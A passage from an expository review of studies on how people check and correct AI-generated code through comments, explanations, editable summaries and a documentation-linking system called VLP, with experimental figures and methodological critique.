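Participants rated assertions with higher scores as more complete, and rated correct assertions as more complete than incorrect ones (2.66 versus 2.35 on average). Kaufman and Murali conclude that programmers can distinguish stronger assertions from weaker ones. But the correlation with the score was only 0.18, so the score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranking of the ratings. This relationship is too weak to rely on when deciding whether a particular assertion covers enough.

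### Adding a comment to the assertion

In four out of five conditions, the assertion came with a comment in English. The comments for the correct assertion about "common" show the four kinds:

| Comment | How it differs from the assertion | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No difference | Returned items occur in both lists, and the result is sorted without repeats |
| Too strict | Adds a condition | As above, and each item occurs exactly once in each list |
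| Too loose | Leaves out a condition | Returned items occur in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Wrong | Adds one condition and leaves out others | The result contains every item the lists have in common |

The loose comment is faithful but incomplete. The wrong comment describes what the function should do, much as GPT-4's unfaithful summaries described the usual version of an algorithm.

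Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments produced no significant improvement over having no comment. The effect of comments was also no different for incorrect assertions, where an exact comment accurately describes a faulty assertion. For the incorrect assertion about "common", an exact comment would have to say something like this invented example: "The result equals the sorted items of the first list that occur in the second list and exactly once in the result." To notice the fault, a reader would still have to think of a list with repeats.

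Participants took longer to judge assertions with exact comments, with no measurable gain. After statistical adjustment, they spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one with no comment.

Loose comments appeared to make participants less accurate than exact ones did, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = 0.037). At that ratio, someone with a 67% chance of judging correctly with an exact comment would have a 54% chance with a loose one. Actual accuracy was 54.3% with loose comments and 62.7% with no comments, although Kaufman and Murali describe the difference between these two figures as anecdotal. Average confidence was higher with loose comments (4.25) than with none (3.99, p = 0.005).

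A plausible reason is that a loose comment makes the assertion seem simpler than it is, so the reader sees that the comment agrees with the docstring and stops before reaching the condition the comment left out. Freely written summaries routinely omit things, so this result matters more for generated documentation than the result for exact comments. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference between correct and incorrect assertions. The experiment allowed several comparisons between kinds of comment, and a p-value of 0.037 would probably not remain significant after correcting for them.

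The finding that exact comments didn't help is similarly uncertain. With about 144 judgements per condition, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of up to about ten percentage points. Exact comments may help a little, but they clearly didn't make poor judges of assertions into good ones.

### From assertions to whole programs

The comments in this experiment explained one line of logic, while generated documentation usually explains a whole program. Participants could also read the function, docstring and assertion themselves, so an English version of the assertion may have taught them little. The result therefore can't show that descriptions are useless to people who don't read code, such as the shop manager, who have no other way to find out what a program does.

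Participants trusted the function and checked the assertion against it, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code trusts the intent and checks the program against it. The experiment was also easier than most reviews in some ways, because each function was short and came with a written purpose, and only one statement could be wrong. Kaufman and Murali expect more complex code to make the problems worse. They used assertions and comments from older models, but checked and sorted them by hand, so the models' age should have little effect on the findings about readers.

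The difficulty of recognising a fault that the text states accurately probably carries over to reviewing generated documentation. Virk and Liu found the same difficulty among business users, who had far less technical knowledge and read much longer explanations.

### How ten developers reached their verdicts

To learn why some assertions were so hard, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people, seven of them professional programmers, to think aloud while judging assertions about the five functions in the table. Each person saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, they started from the docstring or comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected. They used five strategies, often several at once:

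| Strategy | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matched each condition in the assertion with one in the function |
| Logic walk-through | Followed the data through the assertion step by step |
| Positive example | Tried an input and output that the assertion accepts |
| Negative example | Looked for a right result that the assertion rejects |
| Intuition | Decided that it looked right or wrong without a systematic check |

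Clause comparison works well when a condition is missing. The function any_int requires whole numbers, and one participant saw immediately that the incorrect assertion lacked this requirement. Clause comparison works badly for "common", because the incorrect assertion contains something that seems to match each of "sorted", "unique" and "common". A reviewer making the same comparison would also miss the wrong order in the shop's program.

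A negative example can expose a fault in an assertion. For choose_num, which returns −1 if a range contains no even number, one participant tried a range from 3 to 3. The right result is −1, but the assertion rejected it. Participants used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and wanted to confirm it. They seldom looked for a counterexample when an assertion seemed correct, which is when one would have been most useful.

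Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases, and they got seven of those wrong. They got four of the other 38 wrong. Intuition may have caused the errors, or participants may have fallen back on it when an assertion was too hard to work through.

These ten people were right in 39 of 50 cases, or 78%. At the accuracy rates from the main experiment, the figure for the same functions and the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions would be about 56%. Having to explain their reasoning to a researcher may have made people more careful. They may also have been better at the task, since nine of the ten had more than five years of experience. A useful follow-up would test whether asking reviewers for one counterexample before each approval makes them more careful.

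A thorough reader can find errors that automatic checks miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a collection of formal specifications, one of the researchers, an expert, reviewed 300 problems by comparing each part of the specification in order with the problem description, using a fixed list of questions. Review alone found 9 of the 14 known specification errors. In all nine cases, a computer had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. This kind of review takes far more effort than most code reviews. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, so nobody knows how many the review missed.

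### Other evidence on comments and acceptance

Comments can also make programmers more willing to use AI-written code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers a JavaScript problem to solve on their own, then showed them an AI-written solution, with or without AI-written comments, and let them revise their work. Participants who saw comments ended up with code more similar to the AI's, whatever their expertise. The similarity measure ignored comments, so copying them did not affect the result.

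The effect was modest (p = 0.027), and adopting the code can be sensible if the solution is good. Li and colleagues recommend that toolmakers include comments to encourage adoption. For reviewers, that is a drawback if the comments make faulty code equally attractive.

Whether comments improve understanding depends heavily on the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, tested 20 computer science students on 12 pieces of Java code. The effect of comments ranged from a 30% decrease in performance to a 34% increase, depending on the piece. The students rated the comments as helpful, but their ratings didn't consistently match better performance.

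In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025) labelled code with the name of its algorithm and some information about it. The labels raised the median score on a comprehension test by about 23% among 56 participants, without affecting the time they took. An algorithm's name gives readers information they might not work out for themselves, whereas an exact comment on an assertion mostly repeats the assertion. In a review, though, the name could mislead readers into assuming that the code implements the standard version correctly.

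### Explanations of wrong answers

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Most people get these questions wrong. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers had an explanation, some had links to sources, and some had both.

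| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, they also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because Kim and colleagues chose questions whose wrong answer seems more plausible than the right one.

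Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. In a hypothetical calculation that isn't from the study, if Theta were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way, they would answer correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations and 72.1% with them. However, they would catch only 17.2% of Theta's mistakes with explanations, compared with 21.8% without. That would be an improvement for trivia, but a reviewer's job is to catch mistakes, so explanations could make a review worse even while raising overall accuracy.

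Contradictions helped people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

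Generated documentation could provide a similar cue. If a summary describes the shop's program as removing customers inactive for 12 months but lists a cut-off of 180 days, the manager can compare the two figures.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, probably because they let people check the answers. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they opened a source, compared with 24.2% of cases where they had sources but opened none. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. For a programmer, the nearest equivalent of a source is the code. Kim and colleagues' participants were answering unfamiliar questions, and the explanations they read argued for an answer rather than describing a program, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to code review.

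### Code labelled as AI-written

If people accept AI output too readily, telling them that an AI wrote the code might make them more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, a label attributed some passages to an AI tool and included the prompt. Human programmers had written all the code, and other participants saw the same passages without labels, so any difference came from the label.

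Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one of 25 lines. Their eyes jumped equally far between resting points with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, and conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough. Jump length is an indirect measure, and rereading a difficult line could be useful even if the jumps stay the same length. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data didn't show it.

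Participants' expectations influenced what they checked. Twelve of the 32 applied different criteria to labelled code. Those with more trust in AI tended to look at readability and consistency, while those with less trust looked for errors in the logic. Reviewers who trust AI more may therefore pay less attention to faults that make a program do the wrong thing.

Fourteen participants found the prompt useful, although Khojah and colleagues had included it mainly to make the label realistic. Five treated it as a requirement, going back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code does, and two did both.

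Using a prompt as documentation carries the same risk as using a plan. If the prompt says "remove customers inactive for 12 months" but the shop's program uses 180 days, a developer who reads the prompt as a description of the program may expect 12 months and overlook the difference. Developers who treat the prompt as a requirement are looking for such differences. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to measure how many of the faults people found, so it is unknown whether developers who used the prompt as a requirement caught more of them.

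## Correcting code by editing its explanation

Some research systems let a reader who notices a mismatch correct the sentence that describes the faulty code. The system then changes the code to match. This can fail because the reader doesn't find the error, or because the reader finds it but the correction doesn't produce the right code. Most studies score only the final program, so telling these failures apart takes some work.

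### Editing one step of a database query

Much of the early work concerns SQL, the language people use to get information from most databases. An SQL query consists of clauses that name the tables to read, the conditions a record must meet and the columns to return.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, presented a system called STEPS. A model writes a query from the user's question, and fixed rules translate each clause into English. Suppose someone wants the names and ages of all students over 18 except Jordan, but the model forgets about age. (The correct query below is from the paper, but the mistake is invented.) The model writes

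`SELECT name FROM student WHERE name != 'Jordan'`

and STEPS explains the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out, in roughly these words:

1. Read the table "student".
2. Keep the records whose name is not Jordan.
3. Return the name.

The user inserts a step, "Keep the records whose age is greater than 18", and changes the last one to "Return the name and the age". STEPS compares the old and new text. The last step differs only by a column name, so a fixed rule adds that column without using a model. The inserted condition needs a new clause, which a small trained model writes. The ages are in a second table, "info", so another rule connects the two tables by student number and combines the conditions:

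`SELECT name, age FROM student JOIN info ON student.id = info.id WHERE info.age > 18 AND student.name != 'Jordan'`

STEPS doesn't regenerate the condition about Jordan, because the user didn't edit that step. Leaving unedited steps alone makes a repair less likely to break something that was right. In the shop manager's case, changing the cut-off from 180 days to 365 would be a simple replacement that needs no model.

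### People and a perfect reader using STEPS

Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with two earlier repair tools. DIY shows which words of the question correspond to which parts of the query and offers alternatives in drop-down menus, while MISP has users answer yes-or-no questions about parts of the query. The 24 participants had ten minutes with each of the three tools to complete up to eight tasks. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Participants could see the SQL but couldn't edit it directly.

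| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

The differences are statistically significant, and people who had never used SQL did about as well with STEPS as people who knew SQL. But participants still submitted about one wrong query per session with STEPS. They may have missed the error, or noticed it and failed to correct it.

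A simulation in the same paper tested how well each tool fixes errors that have already been found. A script compared each generated query with the correct one, found every faulty clause and supplied a correct description of it. The model originally got 57.6% of the queries right. After the script's corrections, the share rose to 97.9% with STEPS, 64.7% with DIY and 64.4% with MISP. STEPS therefore repaired about 95% of the faulty queries. The other two repaired about one in six, because DIY's drop-down menus and MISP's yes-or-no questions couldn't express most of the corrections.

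The simulation somewhat overstates how well STEPS repairs queries. The script produced its corrections by paraphrasing the tool's own description of the right clause, and the model inside STEPS was trained on text paraphrased in the same way. Real users write less predictably. A common problem in the user study was that users didn't specify which column they meant when two tables had columns with the same name. Still, STEPS repairs errors well enough that finding them matters most. If readers found half of the faulty queries, STEPS would repair about 48% of all faulty queries at the simulated rate, and a perfect repair tool would repair only 50%.

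### No gain over editing the query directly

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested whether such tools are better than editing the SQL by hand. The 26 participants were nine novices, ten people with intermediate knowledge and seven experienced users. The participants received only queries that a model had got wrong. For each query, the researchers randomly assigned direct editing or one of three tools: DIY, MISP or SQLVis, which draws a diagram of the query. The version of DIY in the study also split long queries into smaller ones, explained each in words and showed its result. STEPS was not among the tools.

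| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences between methods is statistically significant. The experiment covered at most about 140 queries per method, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Its scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. If a participant ignored the assigned tool and edited the SQL by hand, the researchers counted the query under direct editing. Experienced users ignored DIY and SQLVis about half the time, while novices usually used them, so a larger share of the experienced users' queries counted under direct editing.

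Participants reportedly did better on errors confined to one place. They repaired 61% of queries with a wrong value and 60% with a wrong condition, such as sorting in the wrong direction, but only 47% of those with an error involving tables. A local error can be fixed with one change, while reading the wrong table can affect columns and conditions elsewhere in the query. However, another results table in the paper gives 33% for value errors and 36% for table errors, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Accuracy fell more clearly with difficulty, from 73% on easy queries to 30% on hard ones.

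These figures also combine finding and fixing errors, but participants' opinions give some idea of how the two differed. Most thought DIY helped them identify the incorrect part of a query, but half didn't find it useful for repairs. Its menus could replace one item with another but couldn't add, remove or rearrange a clause. In the shop's program, such a menu could correct the cut-off but couldn't add the missing backup. Some participants also had no good way to check a repair. One trusted neither their own edits nor the tool's suggestions, and another asked MISP to change a column in one clause and found that it also changed one in a different clause.

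### Why the two results differ

Tian and colleagues found that STEPS was better than DIY and MISP, while Ning and colleagues found that DIY and MISP were no better than direct editing. These findings are compatible, but they don't show that STEPS is better than direct editing, because neither study compared the two, and the studies used different participants and starting queries.

Ning and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement mainly to their difficult queries, which came from strong models on complex databases. That probably explains part of it, because their participants never received a correct query. But both studies drew on the same benchmark, Spider, and STEPS did well even though a quarter of its tasks came from the "extra hard" level, which Ning and colleagues left out. What participants could do without the tool seems at least as important. Someone who knows SQL can repair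 a query by editing it directly, so a tool has to be very good to improve on that. Direct editing is hardly an option for someone who has never used SQL.

SQLucid, a later system from the group behind STEPS, combines explanations with visual highlights and direct editing. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, SQLucid's 30 users reached 85% accuracy, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. These figures are very close to those for STEPS, but the comparison is again with the two weaker tools.

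### When people can fix anything they find

Ipeirotis and Zheng compared a commercial query tool based on GPT-4o with writing SQL by hand. They recruited 20 data analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and assigned ten to each method. Everyone had the same 12 questions about books, geography and US legislators, with hints about which columns to use. Users of the tool checked its SQL directly rather than a description of it, and they could edit the SQL, request a new version or ask for changes in a chat.

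| Measure | GPT-4o tool | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The tool reduced the time per question by 31% after statistical adjustment. The difference in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.08), and one session in which the tool kept timing out accounts for 11 of the 65 wrong answers given with the tool. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 14. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably write better queries. Still, the study shows fairly clearly that getting a query faster didn't help these people answer more questions correctly.

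These users could edit the SQL freely but still gave 65 wrong answers, which can be roughly divided into failures to find the problem and failures to fix it. In 34 cases, the query ran normally and returned a plausible result, so the user had to notice the problem by checking the query against the question. In another 16, the query produced an error message or an empty result, which users could hardly overlook, so they probably noticed the problem but failed to fix it. Most of the rest were timeouts.

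One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A line-by-line description would probably read "Count the authors whose name contains Adam", which is accurate and sounds close to the question. A reader would have to think of the surname Adams to notice the error, but could then correct it easily.

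In recordings of 11 participants, people writing SQL by hand usually explored the tables first. Those using the tool left more of that work to the model and then examined its query, and two of the four recorded checked column names mainly after the query appeared. One disabled part of a query to test the inner part separately. Satisfaction didn't reliably predict success. With the tool, people got 57% of the tasks right when they said something positive along the way and 38% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With hand-written SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was more informative, because people who voiced it got fewer answers right with either method. The sample is very small, but the satisfaction result fits Kaufman and Murali's finding that programmers were equally confident about right and wrong judgements.

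### Reading spreadsheet code back as steps

People who never see the code depend on the explanation and the result. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces an Excel add-in that turns a user's request into Python code, runs the code and hides it. It then uses fixed rules to translate the code into numbered steps that the user can edit and run again.

In one example, a journalist has a table with each astronaut's hours in space and list of missions, and asks for the average mission length. Some cells in the new column are empty. The second step of the generated explanation shows why: the program divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the prefix of space shuttle missions, appears in the list, so it divides by zero for an astronaut who flew only on other spacecraft. The journalist edits the step to count the commas in the list and add one, which gives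 the right number of missions.

The empty cells made this error easy to notice, but it also put wrong values in cells that looked normal. One astronaut in the example, Joseph Acaba, spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of them marked "STS". The correct average is 1,653.5 hours, but the faulty program would give 3,307. If every astronaut had flown on at least one shuttle mission, there would have been no empty cells, and the journalist might never have read the step carefully.

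The add-in regenerates the whole program from the steps. When Liu and colleagues fed unedited steps back into it, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the output changed even though the steps had not. A user who corrects one step could therefore introduce an error in another, which is a good reason to regenerate only the edited part, as STEPS does.

In a study with 24 participants, half used this version and half used one that offered general advice on writing requests. The groups didn't differ significantly in time or number of attempts, although the point estimates were better for the group with general advice. People who saw the steps learned more about what the system could do and how to phrase requests. But because everyone completed all three tasks, the study can't show whether the steps help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

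### Editing comments in ordinary code

Di and Zhang (2025) applied the same idea to general Python programs in *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*. Their tool, PInG, writes a comment for almost every statement. When a comment describes the wrong behaviour, the user edits it, and a model rewrites the code from that point onward. Yuan and colleagues later compared their own tool with PInG.

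One of Di and Zhang's examples is a program that should add up the binary digits of a number and return the total in binary. For 1000, which is 1111101000 in binary and contains six 1s, it should return 110 (six in binary). The faulty program adds the decimal digits, 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and returns 1. Its comment, "Convert N to a string", accurately describes the code. The user has to notice that the program never converts the number to binary, and then change the comment to "Convert N to a binary, and remove its prefix '0b'", after which PInG writes the necessary code.

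The user doesn't need to remember the names of Python functions, but does need to know that Python puts "0b" in front of binary numbers. A shop manager would be unlikely to write a correction telling the model to remove that prefix, though a current model might well remove it without being told.

PInG's comments came from a small model, and Di and Zhang found false information in 16% of a sample of 385. Another 12% were largely correct but left something out. Di and Zhang argue that these flaws have little effect on repairs, because PInG regenerates code only after the user edits a comment. The effect on finding bugs could be greater, since a false comment can hide a bug or lead someone to "correct" code that was right.

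To measure how often editing comments fixes code, two experienced programmers identified the faulty statements in 738 programs that had failed their tests and edited the comments. The results were measured by pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the tests. On one benchmark, HumanEval, one round of edits raised pass@1 from 74.4% to 79.9% for DeepSeek Coder and from 46.3% to 63.4% for an older model, code-davinci-002. These edits repaired about a fifth of DeepSeek Coder's failures and a third of code-davinci-002's. After three rounds, more than half of the failures remained for each of the four models tested.

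These programmers knew every program was faulty and largely agreed on which statements were wrong, so the main difficulty was fixing the errors. STEPS did far better in its simulation, perhaps because SQL has a small, regular set of clauses and the simulation script had the correct answer. The models in PInG were also small by today's standards. Current models would probably repair more of the errors, so finding them would become the larger problem in ordinary code too.

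An edit to the explanation helps only if it is correct. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) gave models comments from a stronger source before they wrote code. Comments describing a correct solution raised pass@1 by 17.2% on average. Similar-looking comments describing a wrong solution made no difference, and comments about a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8%. A reviewer who misunderstands the error therefore can't count on the model to work out the correct explanation.

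Di and Zhang also had 12 people, ten of them professional developers, complete one task with each of three tools.

| Tool | Solved the task | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PInG | 10 of 12 | 14.65 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 of 12 | 16.37 minutes |
| Multi-Turn, which builds a program from successive instructions | 3 of 12 | 19 minutes |

PInG's advantage over Multi-Turn is large, but Multi-Turn gave people no way to correct code it had already written. Its advantage over Copilot amounts to two people and could easily be chance. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures for improvement over Copilot. The success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher and the time 10.5% shorter.) Most participants wrote no tests while working and relied on the comments to understand the code, which is risky when about one comment in six contains a false statement.

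### Letting the model edit the summary

Rewriting a description can be tedious even for someone who knows what is wrong. PASTA, an early tool described in *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), let developers choose between editing a summary of one to three sentences and telling the model what to change. *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. The developer types an instruction, and the model proposes a change to the summary, with additions in green and deletions in red. The developer can correct the proposal before the model changes the code. Afterwards, the tool marks what changed in both the code and the summary.

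Twenty developers used NaturalEdit and a simpler version that only let them edit a fixed summary by hand or give a direct instruction. They completed 95.0% of the work correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the simpler version, in about the same time, but the researchers report no significance test for the difference in correctness. Participants made 72 of 104 changes through the summary with NaturalEdit. They made 95 of 111 changes by direct instruction with the simpler version, so even developers mostly avoided rewriting the summary themselves.

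The tasks involved adding features and adjusting programs, so they provide little evidence about finding existing bugs. But the proposed summary can reveal a misunderstanding before it becomes a bug. When one participant asked for the "best" score, the model changed this to "highest", which made its interpretation explicit. In another case, the summary showed the developer that the model would hard-code month names instead of using a general rule for formatting dates. In 58 of 79 cases, participants accepted the proposed summary without editing it by hand. The researchers regard this as a sign that the tool saved effort, but they don't report how carefully participants read the summaries.

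On standard editing tasks, GPT-4.1 was about 2% less accurate on average when it edited a summary first and then the code than when it edited the code directly. The errors usually happened because the summary left out a limit or special case that the code needed. Accuracy fell more when the original instruction was detailed (4.45%) and barely changed when it was brief and vague (a gain of 0.48%).

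## Verifiable literate programming: rule-based documentation with targeted questions

Tools such as STEPS and PInG turn a corrected sentence into corrected code, but the reader still has to find the sentence that needs correcting. Yuan and colleagues found that about four in five bugs are visible in a line-by-line description of the code. To help users find them, they built a system that has a language model compare this description with the original request, then asks the user about the lines where the two seem to disagree.

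Verifiable literate programming (VLP) derives an explanation of a program from its finished code. In literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed in 1984, a programmer instead writes the program and its explanation together as a text for people to read.

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the shop manager asks for only part of the clean-up: "Remove customers whose last purchase was more than 12 months ago, and keep a backup of the ones you remove." A model writes this function, in which `purchases` lists how many days ago a customer made each purchase:

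```python
def keep_active(customers):
    active = []
    for customer in customers:
        days_ago = min(customer.purchases, default=999)
        if days_ago <= 180:
            active.append(customer)
    return active
```

The function finds each customer's most recent purchase and keeps the customers who bought something in the past 180 days. The cut-off is wrong and there is no backup. The request also didn't say what to do with customers who have never bought anything. Their list of purchases is empty, so the function uses the `default` value, treats them as if they last bought something 999 days ago, and removes them.

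### From Python to restricted English

A Python program has a grammatical structure, which a computer can represent as a syntax tree. In the example, the loop is one branch of the tree, and the condition about 180 days is a smaller branch inside it. VLP works through the tree and applies a fixed translation rule to each part. The result might look like this:

1. Start with an empty list, active.
2. For each customer in customers, do steps 3 and 4.
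3. Find the smallest value in customer.purchases with default = 999, then return to days_ago.
4. If days_ago <= 180, append customer to active.
5. Return active.

The text uses a restricted form of English in which every sentence has only one grammatical reading. In ordinary English, "remove customers and orders older than a year" could mean removing all customers or only the old ones. To design the language, Yuan and colleagues studied how people had described program behaviour in 200 pairs of English texts and programs.

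A model writes the phrases for library calls, such as "Find the smallest value" for `min`. The rules insert the inputs and the name that receives the result, so the model can't leave out an input such as "default = 999". The model also describes some compact expressions for sorting and filtering, which the rules would leave looking like raw Python.

For complicated algorithms, VLP encourages the model writing the program to list properties the user can check instead of reading every step. For example, a sorting function's output should be in order and contain the same items as its input. Long documentation appears in collapsible blocks.

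### Linking the request to the documentation

VLP next divides both texts into small units, such as a single action, condition or formula. The syntax tree shows where the units of the documentation begin and end. A model divides the request, keeping the user's words and leaving out background that doesn't need to be implemented. It also records which actions depend on which conditions. In the example, the removal applies only to customers whose last purchase was more than 12 months ago.

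For each unit of the request, VLP finds the three documentation units closest in meaning, and a model decides which of them correspond to it. The 12-month condition would link to steps 3 and 4, while the backup would link to nothing.

Khojah and colleagues saw some reviewers go back and forth between a prompt and the code, and they recommend tools that link the two without disrupting the review. VLP makes this kind of link, but to the English version of the code.

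A model then checks the linked pairs and the leftover units for the seven types of mismatch from the bug study.

| What the model examines | Mismatch it looks for | Possible question in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the request with no link | Missing step | "Should the program save the customers it removes?" |
| Part of the documentation with no link | Extra step | None |
| Part with no link or an unclear one | Underspecification or lack of domain knowledge | "Should customers who have never bought anything stay?" |
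| Linked pair | Wrong action or wrong value | "Should the cut-off be 365 days instead of 180?" |
| Order and conditions of the whole function | Wrong execution flow | None |

For each library call, VLP also looks up the official description of the function and three functions with similar purposes. If these suggest several plausible behaviours and the request doesn't specify which one is wanted, the model asks the user. For example, `min` is documented as using its default when the list is empty, which could lead a model to ask about customers without purchases. The user is much less likely to overlook such a question than "default = 999" in the middle of a sentence.

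### Answers, repairs and automatic checks

For each question, the interface opens the relevant block of documentation and highlights the suspicious line. The manager answers that the program should save a backup, use 365 days and keep people who have never bought anything. A model then changes the code accordingly.

During the repair, a model checks for technical faults that would be unreasonable to ask a user about, such as calling a library function before setting up what the function needs.

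A tool called CrossHair then uses bounded model checking to test the properties the user has approved. It treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would take the program down each possible path, looking for an input that breaks a property. Suppose the manager has approved "Every customer whose last purchase was at most 365 days ago stays in the list", but the repaired code keeps only those with `days_ago < 365`. CrossHair could find that the program removes a customer whose last purchase was exactly 365 days ago. VLP passes this counterexample to the model for another repair.

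The search stops at some limit, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A property can also be too weak. For example, a program that never removed anyone would satisfy the property about 365 days. Users may well approve such properties, since even the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were poor at judging how much an assertion covers.

### Results with a simulated user

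Yuan and colleagues tested VLP with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all of BigCodeBench and on QuantCodeEval, a May 2026 benchmark in which models write programs based on 30 finance papers. Paying people to answer questions about so many programs would have been very expensive, so a language model simulated the user. It was given the request and the benchmark's reference solution, and it could answer VLP's questions and correct the highlighted lines, but it was not allowed to point out any other fault.

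The comparison included the model's first program with no feedback at all, and three other interactive methods:

| Method | What the user does |
|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT | Answers questions about the request before the model writes the code |
| PInG | Reviews and edits comments in the code |
| TiCoder | Judges whether proposed tests show the right behaviour |

Without feedback, pass@1 ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% depending on the model and benchmark. With VLP, it ranged from 65.4% on the finance programs to 93.5% on BigCodeBench, where VLP clearly outperformed the other methods with both models.

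Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of VLP to see how much each contributed, using the 148 hard tasks of BigCodeBench. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of VLP | Solved with GPT-5.4 | Solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 136 (91.9%) | 98 (66.2%) |
| Without the information on library functions | 126 (85.1%) | 87 (58.8%) |
| Without links between request and documentation | 107 (72.3%) | 87 (58.8%) |

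Without the links, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 29 fewer tasks, nearly three times the drop from removing the library information. Even a strong model apparently finds more mismatches when it compares one small piece of the request with one small piece of the documentation.

The number of questions varied greatly:

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench: questions per task | 8.79 | 2.87 |
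| BigCodeBench: share that led to a code change | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Finance programs: questions per task | 86.07 | 11.63 |
| Finance programs: share that led to a code change | 55.2% | 55.1% |

Nine questions about a program of about 40 lines seem manageable, but 86 would take patience to answer, even for the finance programs, which had more than 300 lines. About 39 of those answers would change nothing. DeepSeek generated far fewer questions, but they weren't more accurate. It probably missed mismatches that GPT-5.4 would have flagged, although the two models were not checking the same programs. A user who chooses DeepSeek because it generates fewer questions may therefore miss more mismatches.

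The share of useful questions doesn't measure how many mismatches went unflagged. Yuan and colleagues rely on pass@1 for that, but pass@1 also depends on whether the model repaired the code correctly after each question was answered.

### What the simulated user knew

A simulated user who has the reference solution always knows what they want, including details that few people would have an opinion about. Their preferences also match the benchmark's tests. In BigCodeBench's task 120, the request describes ten dates but the tests require nine, so the simulated user could answer that nine is right. A real user would presumably ask for ten, and a program that followed their answer would fail the tests.

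Some of VLP's improvement may therefore come from revealing the benchmark's peculiarities to the model. The comparison with the other interactive methods is less affected, because their simulated users had the same information.

To check whether the simulation was realistic, three people scored answers by real and simulated users from 0 to 2 for correctness, without knowing which were which. The researchers calculated consistency as

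consistency = 1 − (average difference in score / 2)

For VLP, the simulated user's consistency with real users was 0.69, close to the 0.72 that real users had with one another. But a consistency of 0.69 means an average difference of 0.62 points on a two-point scale, and the formula doesn't measure who scored higher. The result would be the same if the simulated user always scored 2 and real users averaged 1.38.

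The simulated user was less realistic for PInG, with a consistency of 0.64 compared with 0.87 among people. The large-scale comparison may therefore misjudge how well real users would do with PInG.

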